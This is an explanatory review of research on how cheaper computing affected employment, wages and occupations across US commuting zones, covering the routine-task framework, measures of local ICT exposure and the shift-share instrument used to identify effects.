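# Computers and Local Jobs in the United States: What Regional Comparisons Show About Employment, Wages and Occupations

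## Routine work, cheap computers and local labour markets

Information and communication technology (ICT) means computers, software, networks and the equipment that runs them. From about 1980 it became cheap across the whole United States at the same time, but places differed in how much of their work it could do. Manufacturing towns and insurance centres employed many people in repetitive assembly or record-keeping, while resorts and farming counties employed few. Economists use these differences to study whether the places more exposed to ICT lost jobs or whether the jobs there changed into other kinds. They also ask what the local results imply for the country as a whole, since there is no similar country unaffected by ICT to compare it with.

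### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

Most of this research starts from an account of what computers do at work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) broke jobs down into tasks and asked which of them a machine could take over. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed instructions. Some tasks that are easy for people therefore counted as nonroutine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read messy handwriting on a cheque without much effort, for example, but in 2003 nobody could state the steps in computer code.

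A bookkeeper, a manager and a cleaner show how this plays out. The bookkeeper enters figures, adds them up and checks that the totals agree. Every step follows a rule, so software can replace the bookkeeper's labour. The manager solves problems, persuades people and coordinates their work, which economists call abstract tasks. Software of that period could not do these things, but it supplied quick and accurate figures to the person who did, and so made an hour of managing worth more. The cleaner works in rooms that are never laid out quite the same way, and has to see and adjust. This is a manual task in the narrow sense that the literature gives the word: physical work that follows no fixed script. Autor and colleagues expected computers neither to replace much of it nor to help much with it. (Repetitive assembly is physical too, but its steps are fixed, so it counts as routine.)

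Most jobs mix these tasks, and a machine can reduce demand for workers without doing their whole job. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over many of a bank teller's functions even though they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The same paper puts the argument into a small model. Output $Q$ comes from routine work, which either people ($L_R$) or computers ($C$) can do, and from nonroutine work ($L_N$), which only people can do:

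$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Because $L_R$ and $C$ are added together inside the bracket, people and computers are perfect substitutes at routine tasks. Pay for a unit of routine work therefore equals the price of the computing that can replace it, and a 10 per cent fall in that price lowers pay by 10 per cent. Firms respond by using more routine input in total, which makes nonroutine work more productive and raises its relative pay. Workers who were close to indifferent between the two kinds of task switch to nonroutine work, and computers take over their routine work.

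The model covers abstract work but leaves out manual work such as cleaning. It also assumes that every worker always works, so total employment cannot fall, whatever happens to the price of computers. The model can predict a change in the mix of tasks, but only data can show whether exposed places lost jobs.

The line between routine and nonroutine tasks also depends on the technology of the time. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that machine learning infers rules from patterns in data instead of following a script written in advance. A machine may therefore now be able to do a task even if nobody can write down the rules for it. The 2003 definition still fits the technology available between 1980 and the mid-2000s well.

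### The fall in the cost of computing

The best-known study of computers and local labour markets, Autor and Dorn's *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), cites an estimate that the real cost of computing fell by 60 to 70 per cent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s. The estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with hand calculation and the abacus, and calculated the cost of a standard computation on each (*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, 2007).

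Nordhaus's rates are logarithmic, and a logarithmic fall of 69 per cent is an ordinary fall of 50 per cent. The range that Autor and Dorn cite therefore means that the price of a given amount of computing roughly halved each year. Nordhaus's average for the years after 1980 is 64 per cent a year, or about 47 per cent in ordinary terms. Over 25 years, that rate cut the price by a factor of nearly nine million.

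Other measures fell more slowly. The official US price index for computers fell by 23 per cent a year relative to general prices between 1969 and 2004, again in logarithmic terms. Nordhaus prices raw computing performance and leaves out the cost of software and other things a computer needs to be useful. Comparisons between places do not depend on which series is better, because they require only that prices fell steeply everywhere at about the same time. Coyle and Hampton (2023) find that computation kept getting cheaper after Nordhaus's data end, with a slowdown only since the mid-2010s.

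### Job polarisation in the national figures

Over the same years the mix of American jobs shifted in a way that roughly matches the task account. Autor and Dorn report that between 1980 and 2005 machine operators and assemblers fell from 9.9 to 4.6 per cent of hours worked, while service occupations rose from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent. Service occupations are low-paid jobs of in-person help or care, such as cleaning, food service and home health aid, and are a much narrower group than "the service sector". Office work's share of employment stopped growing and began to fall at about the time computers arrived. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), office and administrative support grew from under 12 per cent of US employment in 1950 to about 17 per cent in 1980, and by 2019 was back at its 1950s level.

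Economists call the overall pattern job polarisation: high-paid and low-paid occupations grow relative to those in the middle, where much of the routine work was. Autor and colleagues found that the shift away from routine tasks was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The link was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and strengthened in each later decade, which gives some reason to connect polarisation with computers.

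Hunt and Nunn (2019) question whether the national pattern is real. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, they argue that the growth in low-wage occupations before 2000 is an artefact. The Census Bureau redefined its occupation codes in 2000, and no conversion makes the old and new codes properly comparable. Once Hunt and Nunn allow for this change, the employment share of low-wage occupations trends upward only from 2002 to 2012, and the same holds for service occupations alone. When they grouped workers by hourly pay instead of occupation, the middle group shrank, but nearly all of the movement was upward, and the lowest-paid group also shrank slightly.

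They conclude from this timing that computers cannot explain polarisation, because computerisation began long before 2002. That seems too strong, since their own figures show that the share in low-wage occupations was rising among workers without a college education, and they concede that growing education could hide polarisation. Still, the national evidence is clearly weaker for the growth of low-paid work than for the decline of middle-wage work. Comparing places only partly solves the problem of changing occupation codes. A change that moves every area's figures equally drops out of the comparison, but one that reclassifies clerks more than farmhands does not, because some areas have many more clerks than others.

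Polarisation also describes only a particular period. Deming and colleagues find that in recent years low-paid and middle-paid occupations have both declined relative to high-paid ones, which grew, and that growth in low-paid service jobs stalled after 2010. They also find that, by their measure, there was less movement between occupations in the computer-era years from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period back to 1880.

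### Why compare places?

Even if the national figures were beyond dispute, they would cover only one country's history, in which the price of computing fell while women entered paid work in large numbers, education levels rose and much else changed. Autor and colleagues describe an experiment that would isolate the effect of cheaper computing by comparing two identical economies, closed to each other, after the price of computing collapsed in only one. Because nobody can run that experiment, researchers have, in the paper's words, "only a single macroeconomic time series".

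They addressed this by comparing industries. All industries faced the same fall in computer prices, but those with more routine work had more use for computers. The same reasoning applies to places. If computers replace routine labour, their effects should be larger where more people did routine work to begin with, and comparing places removes the effect of anything that changed equally everywhere. Autor and Dorn measure this starting point with the routine employment share, the fraction of an area's workers in the most routine-intensive third of occupations.

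Comparisons between places fall short of the ideal experiment in two respects. First, areas with much routine work differ from the rest in other ways, so researchers often use instrumental variables to isolate the part of exposure unrelated to those differences. Second, places trade with one another and exchange workers, so what happens in one affects others. A difference between places also does not measure the total national effect, because any effect computers had on all areas equally cancels out.

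### Commuting zones

Most of the studies define local labour markets as commuting zones, which are groups of counties joined by strong commuting ties. The US Department of Agriculture developed these zones in the 1980s because existing maps represented rural areas badly, according to *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, documentation from its Economic Research Service.

The method starts with pairs of counties. For counties A and B it adds the number of people who live in A and work in B to the number who do the reverse, and divides by the smaller county's workforce:

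$$\text{commuting tie} = \frac{C_{AB} + C_{BA}}{\min(W_A, W_B)}$$

A computer program joins the two counties with the strongest tie, treats them as one unit, joins the next strongest pair, and repeats this until the remaining ties are too weak. The original cut-off was low, at an average tie of about 2 per cent. The procedure gave 741 zones for 1990, published in *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* (Tolbert and Sizer, 1996). Leaving out Alaska and Hawaii gives the 722 mainland zones used throughout this literature.

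States are too coarse a unit for studying local labour markets. Buffalo and Manhattan are both in New York State but share hardly any commuters, while many people who work in Manhattan live in New Jersey. Metropolitan areas are based on commuting, but each must have an urban core. Commuting zones cover every county, whereas metropolitan areas and the smaller "micropolitan" areas together leave out 61 per cent of counties, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's guide for users.

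Commuting zones also have weaknesses. Nobody ever defined the labour market that a zone should capture, so the cut-off for grouping counties is a judgement call, and a different one would give larger or smaller zones. For 1980 and 1990, an expert also moved counties that looked misplaced, which probably improved the map, but did not record the rules. The preliminary 2020 version skipped that step, and its program put San Diego in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car.

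### How to read the estimates

The studies report most of their results as regression coefficients. A regression finds the line that best fits the data, and the coefficient is the slope of that line. In an invented example, a researcher takes all 722 zones, relates the ten-year change in each zone's employment rate (the share of working-age people with a job) to its routine employment share at the start, and finds a coefficient of −0.10. For each extra percentage point of routine employment, the line predicts a change in the employment rate that is 0.10 percentage points lower. If 25 per cent of workers were in routine occupations in one zone and 35 per cent in another, the predicted change is one percentage point lower in the second zone.

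A percentage point is the difference between two percentages when that difference is one. If the employment rate falls from 70 to 69 per cent, it has fallen by one percentage point, or about 1.4 per cent of its starting level.

The standard error measures how precise the estimate is, and studies usually print it in brackets beside or below the coefficient. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with values up to two standard errors either side of the estimate. With a standard error of 0.03, the plausible range around the invented coefficient of −0.10 runs from −0.16 to −0.04. Zero is outside that range, so economists would call the result statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.08, the range would run from −0.26 to 0.06. The data would then be compatible with either a large loss or a small gain, so the result would not show that routine work made no difference.

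Autor and colleagues compared 140 industries, relating each one's percentile rank in computer use in 1997 to the routine share of its tasks in 1960. The coefficient was 1.85, with a standard error of 0.48. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960 therefore ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use, on average, which corresponds to roughly 13 percentage points more of its workers using a computer. The plausible range for the coefficient, about 0.9 to 2.8, is wide but well above zero. However, the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries, so many computerised much more or less than expected from their routine share.

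The coefficient measures a difference between zones, so even a precise estimate doesn't show whether employment rose or fell overall. In the invented example, the coefficient would be −0.10 if the employment rate rose by two points in the less routine zone and by one in the more routine zone. It would also be −0.10 if the rate fell by three points in the first zone and by four in the second.

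## How local exposure to ICT is measured

Researchers measure local exposure to ICT in two ways. Some estimate susceptibility, meaning how much of an area's work a computer could do. Others measure adoption, meaning how much ICT the area's firms have. An area can be high on one measure and low on the other. In 1980, a town with many typists was highly susceptible to the personal computer (PC) but had hardly any PCs, since IBM did not introduce its PC until 1981.

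Adoption is closer to what the studies are about, but firms choose whether to adopt. A growing firm buys computers and also hires people, so a researcher might wrongly credit the computers with the jobs. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring susceptibility before the computers arrive, but they then have to show that firms in susceptible places did buy more computers.

### The routine employment share

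The standard measure of susceptibility is Autor and Dorn's routine employment share. It starts from the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which the US Department of Labor rated what each occupation required of workers. Autor and Dorn turned these ratings into scores from 0 to 10 for each occupation's routine, manual and abstract tasks. The scores measure these tasks indirectly. The routine score, for example, averages the ratings for finger dexterity and for working to set limits, tolerances or standards.

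The three scores for occupation $k$ then give its routine task intensity (RTI):

$$RTI_k = \ln(T^R_k) - \ln(T^M_k) - \ln(T^A_k)$$

Here $T^R$, $T^M$ and $T^A$ are the routine, manual and abstract scores, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The formula is equivalent to $\ln\left(\frac{T^R}{T^M T^A}\right)$, so RTI is high when an occupation has a lot of routine work and little manual or abstract work.

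Autor and Dorn next ranked all occupations by RTI and counted down from the top until they had covered a third of American workers in 1980. They called those occupations routine and all others nonroutine. The routine employment share of area $j$ is then:

$$RSH_j = \frac{\text{workers in routine occupations in area } j}{\text{all workers in area } j}$$

Take an invented town with 10,000 workers in four occupations, and suppose that the national cut-off falls at an RTI of 0.9.

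| Occupation | Routine score | Manual score | Abstract score | RTI | Workers | Routine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 8 | 1 | 2 | ln(4) = 1.39 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Machine operators | 9 | 3 | 1 | ln(3) = 1.10 | 1,600 | Yes |
| Cleaners | 2 | 4 | 1 | ln(0.5) = −0.69 | 3,900 | No |
| Managers | 2 | 1 | 8 | ln(0.25) = −1.39 | 2,500 | No |

The clerks and machine operators make up 3,600 of the 10,000 workers, so the routine employment share is 0.36. That is high compared with real areas. The national average in 1980 was 0.33, because the cut-off is set at the top third. The share was 0.294 in the area at the 20th percentile and 0.365 in the area at the 80th, a difference of only about seven percentage points.

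The logarithms make RTI very sensitive to scores near zero. As a score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a desk job with almost no manual content would get an enormous RTI regardless of its routine score. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), who use the same measure in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States*, deal with this by raising the lowest 5 per cent of manual scores to the 5th percentile, and they do the same for abstract scores. This prevents the extreme cases, but a low manual score can still inflate a job's RTI. A job with scores of 3 for routine, 0.5 for manual and 2 for abstract would have the same RTI as the machine operators above, with a third of their routine score.

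### Factory cities and office cities

Detroit has a high routine employment share because of its production workers, while New York and San Francisco have high shares because of their clerks in banks, insurers and head offices. If most of the invented town's factory closed and the town ended up with 3,000 clerks and 600 machine operators, its routine share would still be 0.36.

Autor and colleagues compare the most routine-intensive quarter of commuting zones with the average zone. In the top quarter, clerical and retail sales jobs employed 16.3 per cent of working-age people, against 14.1 per cent in the average zone, and routine production jobs employed 9.9 per cent, against 7.9 per cent. Managers, professionals and technicians were also more common there. Manual jobs, which here include services, transport, repair, construction, farming and mining, were less common. A zone with a low routine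 share therefore tends to have many manual workers, and only rarely has a high concentration of professionals.

Routine-intensive areas are also spread widely across the country. The routine share, averaged over 1990 and 2000, was 31.3 per cent in the typical zone of the East North Central division, around the Great Lakes, and 26.5 per cent in the typical zone of the Mountain division, the lowest of any division. Differences within a single state can be larger, and the share varied by as much as ten percentage points among Californian zones with more than 750,000 people. Researchers can therefore compare areas under the same state laws and in the same regional economy.

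Because the score combines clerks and factory workers, two areas with the same score may have been exposed to different machines at different times. Researchers cannot identify these differences from the score alone.

Differences between areas in the routine share also shrink over time. Studies usually recalculate the share at the start of each decade, keeping the same list of routine occupations. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports a gap between the 75th and 25th percentile areas of 6 percentage points in 1980, 4.0 in 1990 and 3.3 in 2000. Computers probably caused some of that narrowing, since areas with many routine jobs had the most to lose. An area that automated its offices early would then look less exposed in 2000 because it had already lost routine jobs. This is one reason researchers often predict the routine share from an area's mix of industries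 in 1950.

### Personal computers per employee

*Labor Supply and Personal Computer Adoption* (Doms and Lewis, 2006) built a measure of computer adoption that later studies borrowed. The data came from Harte-Hanks, a private company that surveyed business establishments (individual workplaces, such as a factory or a bank branch) about their equipment. Doms and Lewis used the surveys from even-numbered years between 1990 and 2002, with about 80,000 usable establishments a year.

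A simple count of PCs per employee would partly reflect what each city does for a living, because an insurance office has more PCs per head than a furniture factory wherever it is. Doms and Lewis therefore compared establishments of the same industry and size. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each year:

$$\text{PCs per employee}_i = \alpha_{\text{industry, size}} + \beta_{\text{city}} + \varepsilon_i$$

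The term $\alpha$ is the usual number of PCs per employee for an establishment of that industry and size, with more than 950 combinations of the two. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers factors specific to establishment $i$. The measure of local adoption is $\beta$, the extra number of PCs per employee associated with being in a particular city.

The differences between cities were large. Around 1990, establishments in the San Francisco Bay Area had 15.8 more PCs per 100 employees than comparable ones in Hickory, a furniture-making centre in North Carolina. By about 2000 the gap had grown to 27.9. Cities that were ahead at the start of the decade tended to be ahead at the end, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two dates.

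Doms and Lewis checked two possible explanations for the differences in PCs per employee between cities. Firms in some cities might have owned fewer PCs because they relied on older mainframes or minicomputers, or a city might have had many PCs because it had branches of companies that bought a lot of them everywhere. Allowing for the other systems in use changed most cities' figures by less than one PC per 100 employees, and allowing for the parent company changed them by less than two, so the differences seem to be local.

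The measure counts PCs without regard to how they are used, so a clerk's PC for processing invoices counts the same as a manager's PC for reading email. The Harte-Hanks sample was not random, and its establishments seem to have been more technologically advanced than others. Doms and Lewis left out retail, farming and mining because coverage was poor, and they also chose to exclude producers of information technology. They had to assume that establishments in the same industry do the same work in every city. Their example is a commercial bank in New York and one in Houma, Louisiana, which may well need different equipment.

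A larger difficulty is that cities with more educated workers used more PCs. The share of workers with a college education alone accounted for close to half of the variation in PC use between cities. A relationship between local wages and PC use may therefore reflect the effect of having many graduates.

### IT budgets and software

The Harte-Hanks survey continued as the Ci Technology Database. The business passed to the Aberdeen Group, now part of the marketing company Spiceworks Ziff Davis, according to *CI Technology Historical Data (1996-2022)*, a UC Irvine Libraries guide for the university's researchers. The university's contract for its historical files, which cover 1996 to 2022, ends in September 2027 and cannot be renewed. The guide lists no other source for the data, so other researchers may find it hard to check results that depend on them.

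In *IT and Urban Polarization* (2021), Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro used the 2015 edition, which has hardware and software details for over 200,000 sites. Their main measure is the IT budget per worker, which covers much more than a count of PCs and is available for every site in their sample. On average, those sites employed 53 per cent of a metropolitan area's workers according to one national business database and 73 per cent according to another. But the economists acknowledge that a total budget mixes spending that replaces clerks with spending that helps engineers.

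It is also unclear how much of the budget data was observed rather than estimated. A vendor's listing, Dun & Bradstreet's *Spiceworks Ziff Davis (Aberdeen)*, describes the current budget file as the output of a "sophisticated proprietary model". If the 2015 figures were produced the same way, some differences between areas may reflect the model's assumptions, such as how much a firm of a given size and revenue spends. The file also has an item for IT staff. If the total includes staff costs, an area where programmers are expensive will have a higher IT budget than another area with identical equipment.

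To measure automation more directly, Eeckhout and colleagues also looked at enterprise resource planning software, which joins a company's accounts, personnel records, orders and supplies in one system and so reduces the need for clerical work. However, the data cover only 16 to 20 per cent of workers and about 1 per cent of establishments in the average metropolitan area. The measure is also just the fraction of establishments that have such software, so it doesn't show how much they use it.

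Job advertisements provide more detail about software. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, examined more than eight million online adverts for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. Because an advert names the employer and the job title, they could see when a firm began asking for new software in a particular position. They combined the adverts into an index of technology use for each commuting zone.

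Adverts cover only the jobs that firms are trying to fill, and mention only the software that employers think worth listing. The programs listed most often were ordinary ones such as Microsoft Word and Excel, which many offices had used for years. An employer may also start to list Excel because applicants are plentiful and it can be more selective, even if it has installed no new software. This is a particular concern here because the data skip from 2007 to 2010, across a severe recession. The series also begins more than 25 years after the PC was introduced, so it covers only the later stages of office computerisation.

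### Internet access and IT capital

Internet measures begin in the 1990s. The Harte-Hanks survey recorded which internet technologies establishments used, so it measures adoption, as the PC counts do, and has the same gaps in coverage. Data on broadband availability show only whether firms and households could have bought a connection. The Federal Communications Commission has collected these data from internet providers since about 2000. For years the reports overstated access. Early reports counted a provider as present in a postal code if it had even one customer there, and later reports counted a whole census block as covered if a provider could serve one address in it. The errors are likely to be worst in rural areas, where a postal code can extend over many miles.

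Another approach needs no local technology data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the national accounts, estimates how much computing equipment and software each industry owns across the country. A researcher can spread these national figures over areas according to where each industry's workers are:

$$\text{Exposure}_j = \sum_i \frac{E_{ij}}{E_j} \, \Delta K_i$$

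In this formula, $E_{ij}/E_j$ is the share of area $j$'s workers who are in industry $i$, and $\Delta K_i$ is the national growth in that industry's IT capital per worker. Economists call this a shift-share measure. Suppose IT capital grows by \$10,000 per worker in finance and by \$2,000 per worker everywhere else. An area with 20 per cent of its workers in finance then has an exposure of \$3,600 per worker, and an area with 5 per cent has an exposure of \$2,400.

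The industry figures are annual, go back well before 1980 and include mainframes and software as well as PCs. Their weakness is the assumption that a bank in Hickory invests exactly as much per worker as a bank in San Francisco, so a shift-share measure captures only differences in industry mix. Doms and Lewis's measure has the opposite weakness, because they removed the effect of industry mix and kept the local differences that remained. Two studies of "local ICT" could therefore measure almost entirely different things.

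### Does the routine share predict computer adoption?

Autor and Dorn tested whether firms in routine-intensive areas bought more computers, using a commuting-zone version of Doms and Lewis's PC measure. They related the growth in PCs per employee over each decade to the routine employment share at the start of that decade. For the 1980s they treated the 1990 level as the growth, since there were almost no PCs in 1980.

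The coefficient on the routine share was 0.695 for 1980–1990 and 0.490 for 1990–2000. At the 1980s coefficient, an area at the 80th percentile of the routine share would have gained about five more PCs per 100 employees over the decade than an area at the 20th percentile, where the share was 7.1 percentage points lower. Autor and Dorn put the gap in adoption between two such areas at about one standard deviation (roughly an area's typical distance from the average), so the link is substantial for a measure built entirely from occupations.

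The PC measure already adjusts for industry and size, so the result cannot simply mean that routine-intensive industries buy more PCs. Establishments in the same industry and of similar size had more PCs if they were in an area with more routine work. The test does not settle the role of education, however. Office cities such as San Francisco had both high routine shares and many graduates, and Doms and Lewis's results suggest that the graduates alone would have attracted PCs.

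The smaller coefficient for the 1990s fits the change in how PCs were used. Doms and Lewis describe the early PC as mainly a stand-alone device for spreadsheets and word processing, which later became a means of communication as well. Spreadsheets and word processing are most useful where there are many clerks, whereas almost any office can use email.

The link may have disappeared by the 2010s. Across 217 metropolitan areas, Eeckhout and colleagues found no clear relation between the 1980 share of routine office jobs and IT budgets per worker in 2015. An area one standard deviation (1.8 percentage points) above the average in routine office work had a predicted budget only 0.4 per cent higher, with a plausible range from about 1 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. This does not overturn the earlier finding, because it concerns budgets 35 years later, leaves out factory work, and holds constant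 each area's 1980 industry mix, which is much of what made some areas routine-intensive. But it suggests that the 1980 routine share is a poor guide to which areas spend most on ICT today.

### Old task scores and a sharp cut-off

The task scores date from 1977, so they describe jobs before the PC could change them. That suits a study that starts in 1980, but the scores become less suitable with every later decade. Dillender and Forsythe cite figures from the economist Alan Krueger showing that the share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46 per cent in 1984 to 77 per cent in 1989. A secretary in 2000 therefore did a different job from a secretary in 1977, but both get the same score when the routine share is calculated.

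Tasks also change because of the technology under study. Dillender and Forsythe found that when firms began asking for new software skills, they also added tasks from finance, law and management to their office jobs. Fixed scores can therefore give different results for two areas that adopted the same software. An area where clerks kept their job titles but took on more complicated work would show no change, while an area where firms replaced clerks with analysts would show a fall in routine employment. Studies of artificial intelligence use newer scores but have the same difficulty with jobs whose tasks change while their titles stay the same.

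The yes-or-no cut-off also discards information. In the invented town, clerks with an RTI of 1.39 and machine operators with 1.10 count equally, while an occupation at 0.89 would not count at all. Moving the cut-off from 0.9 to 1.2 would drop the machine operators and reduce the town's routine share from 0.36 to 0.20. Real areas have hundreds of occupations, so their shares change much less abruptly, but no theory requires the cut-off to be at the top third. Autor and Dorn tried other cut-offs and reached similar results, so their findings probably do not depend on exactly where it falls. Every version still uses the 1977 scores, so moving the cut-off does not correct any errors in how routine those scores rate an occupation.

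## Separating the effect of computers from other local changes

Areas with many routine jobs already differed from others before computing became cheap, and those differences could have changed local employment after 1980 even if computers had stayed expensive. Researchers start by controlling for the differences they can measure. Autor and Dorn also use only the part of an area's share of routine jobs that its 1950 industries predict.

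### The standard regression

Most of the studies estimate some version of this equation:

$$\Delta Y_{jt} = \beta\, RSH_{jt} + \delta_t + \phi_{s(j)} + \gamma' X_{jt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here $\Delta Y_{jt}$ is the change in an outcome, such as the share of workers in service occupations, in commuting zone $j$ over decade $t$. $RSH_{jt}$ is the routine employment share at the start of the decade, and $\beta$ is the coefficient the studies report. Each zone appears once per decade.

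Because the outcome is a change, permanent differences between zones in its level drop out. A resort that has always had many restaurant workers affects the result only if their share grows unusually fast or slowly. The period effect $\delta_t$ removes anything that moved all zones equally in a decade. The state effect $\phi_{s(j)}$ gives each state its own trend, so the regression compares Buffalo only with other zones in New York State. Some studies use the nine census divisions instead of states, which leaves more variation but means the zones being compared are less alike.

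The controls $X_{jt}$ are other features of the zone at the start of the decade, typically the shares of college graduates, immigrants and manufacturing workers. Holding these constant can remove part of the effect of computers. If computers drew graduates to a zone in the 1980s, for example, then its 1990 share of graduates is partly a result of computers.

Everything else that affects the outcome is in $\varepsilon_{jt}$, and the estimate of $\beta$ is unbiased only if the routine share is unrelated to $\varepsilon_{jt}$. A local boom can violate this condition. Suppose two towns in the same state each normally have 100,000 workers, with 30,000 in routine jobs and 10,000 in service occupations. In 1980, a factory in one town brings in 5,000 machine operators from elsewhere to meet a surge in orders. That town's routine share rises to 33.3 per cent, and its service share falls from 10 to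 9.5 per cent, although no service worker has lost a job. By 1990 the surge has ended, the extra operators have left and both shares are back to normal.

The service share grew about 0.48 percentage points more in the town with more routine work in 1980. Dividing this by the 3.3-point gap in the routine share gives a coefficient of 0.14, even though computers had no effect in either town. The bias would be negative if the operators' spending had supported 2,000 extra service jobs that disappeared when they left. The coefficient would then be −0.45. Period and state effects do not remove the bias, because the boom happened in only one town.

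### The 1950 instrument

A boom in 1980 cannot have influenced which industries a town had in 1950. Autor and Dorn therefore predict each zone's routine share from its 1950 industries and use the prediction as an instrumental variable:

$$\widehat{RSH}_j = \sum_i E_{ij,1950} \times R_{i,-j,1950}$$

$E_{ij,1950}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in zone $j$ in 1950. $R_{i,-j,1950}$ is the routine share among that industry's workers in the same year, in every state except the zone's own. *Untangling Trade and Technology* uses the same instrument and leaves out the home state to avoid a mechanical link. Otherwise, Detroit's car workers would count toward the car industry's routine share, which is then used to predict Detroit's routine share.

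Two invented zones in the same state show the calculation.

| Industry | Routine share in other states | Share of workers in zone A | Share of workers in zone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and insurance | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Textile mills | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Shops and other services | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Farming | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Predicted routine share** | | **32.0%** | **17.7%** |

The prediction is based only on each zone's industries and how much routine work those industries involved elsewhere, not on the work people in the zone did.

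The instrument must meet two conditions. First, the predicted share must be related to the actual routine share in the decades under study. Second, once the regression includes the controls, the predicted share must be unrelated to any other cause of the outcome. This means that a zone's 1950 industries must affect its later service employment only through its routine share.

Researchers can check the first condition with a "first-stage" regression of the actual routine share on the predicted one. Autor and colleagues report a coefficient that is close to 1 in 1950 and falls in each later period, reaching 0.27 in 2000. The 14-point gap between the invented zones would have shrunk to about 4 points by then. Autor and colleagues consider the decline natural because starting conditions matter less over time. The coefficient is at least six times its standard error in every decade, so the instrument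 remains strong by the usual standards.

The fading still matters because it magnifies any failure of the second condition. With one instrument, the estimate is a ratio:

$$\hat\beta_{IV} = \frac{\text{effect of the predicted share on the outcome}}{\text{effect of the predicted share on the actual share}}$$

If each extra point of predicted share raised the service share by 0.02 points through some route unrelated to routine work, this would add 0.02 to the estimate with a first-stage coefficient of 1, and 0.074 with a coefficient of 0.27.

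That is large relative to the actual results. Autor and Dorn's main outcome is the share of workers without a college education who work in service occupations. With the fullest set of controls, the coefficient on the routine share is 0.111 with ordinary regression and 0.149 with the instrument. In 1980, the zones at the 80th and 20th percentiles of routine share were 7.1 percentage points apart. For a gap of that size, the predicted difference in the growth of the service share is about 0.8 percentage points a decade with ordinary regression and 1.1 with the instrument.

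If temporary booms like the one in the example had produced the positive result, the instrument should have reduced the coefficient, but the coefficient rose by about a third. Short-lived fluctuations and sampling errors in the routine share may have pulled the ordinary estimate towards zero. The instrument also gives more weight to zones whose economies still resembled those of 1950, where the effect may have been larger. But a direct effect of the 1950 industries could also have raised the coefficient. The comparison therefore makes temporary booms an unlikely explanation for the positive result, but lasting differences between zones could still explain it.

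### What a shift-share instrument requires

The 1950 instrument is a shift-share measure, like the IT capital measure described earlier. Each zone's industry shares are the "shares", and each industry's routine share is the "shift", although here it is a level rather than a change. Economists often call such instruments Bartik instruments, after Timothy Bartik, who used one in a 1991 book. About an eighth of all instruments in National Bureau of Economic Research working papers are explicitly shift-share, according to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024). Researchers were often vague about why these instruments should be valid, but recent work sets out two possible justifications.

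The first relies on the local shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, prove that a shift-share estimate is numerically identical to one that uses every industry's local share as a separate instrument and weights these instruments using the national figures. The shares may therefore be related to the level of service employment, but not to how it would have changed if computing had stayed expensive. For example, zones with a lot of insurance in 1950 would need to have had the same later trend in service jobs as zones with little insurance, and the same applies to textiles, farming and every other industry.

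An estimate of this kind can depend heavily on a few industries. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues split it into separate estimates, one for each industry share, and calculate the weight each receives. These Rotemberg weights add up to one, though some can be negative. In a standard application to wages and employment, five industries had over 40 per cent of the weight, and oil and gas extraction had the most. Much of the result therefore came from comparing places that had oil and gas with places that did not, even though the regression appeared to use the whole American economy.

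The other justification relies on the national shifts. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) allows the local shares to be related to other causes of the outcome, provided that there are many shifts and they are as good as random. Their later guide uses the example of a government that assigns subsidies to industries by lottery. Zones that specialise in skilled industries may differ from others in many ways, but with many industries in the lottery they will not systematically get larger subsidies. A strict lottery is not necessary, as long as the industries with larger subsidies are not concentrated in zones where the outcome would have risen or fallen anyway.

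### Which justification fits the 1950 instrument?

The amount of routine work in each industry in 1950 was not random. Industries with a lot of it, such as banking and textiles, also differed from farming or construction in pay, education and location. Borusyak and colleagues recommend checking whether the shifts are related to industry characteristics that might affect the outcome. They found no such relationship for Chinese import growth, using measures that included wages, skills and earlier investment in computers. The routine share would almost certainly fail such a check, since it describes the work an industry's employees do.

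The estimate has to rely on differences in exposure between zones, because the fall in computing prices was common to every zone and can't identify the effect by itself. Borusyak and colleagues explain that a single national series can be enough if it moves up and down unpredictably over many periods. Computing prices only fell, and the data cover just three periods after 1980.

That leaves the first justification, which matches how Autor and Dorn describe their study. When researchers emphasise that places had different exposure to a common shock, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign of a shares-based design. But industry shares are what Borusyak and colleagues call "generic", meaning that they measure a zone's exposure to almost anything that happens to its industries. Economists have used lagged industry shares to study both Chinese imports and industrial robots. If a zone's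 textile share affects its later employment through imports, it is not a valid instrument for computers unless the regression fully controls for imports.

A zone's industrial history may have affected local jobs in many ways other than through computers. Banks and insurers were concentrated in large cities, which may have continued to attract graduates and immigrants for reasons unrelated to office software. Old industrial cities had strong unions and ageing factories. Offshoring and spending by rich households are rival explanations for the growth in service jobs, and both may also result from that history.

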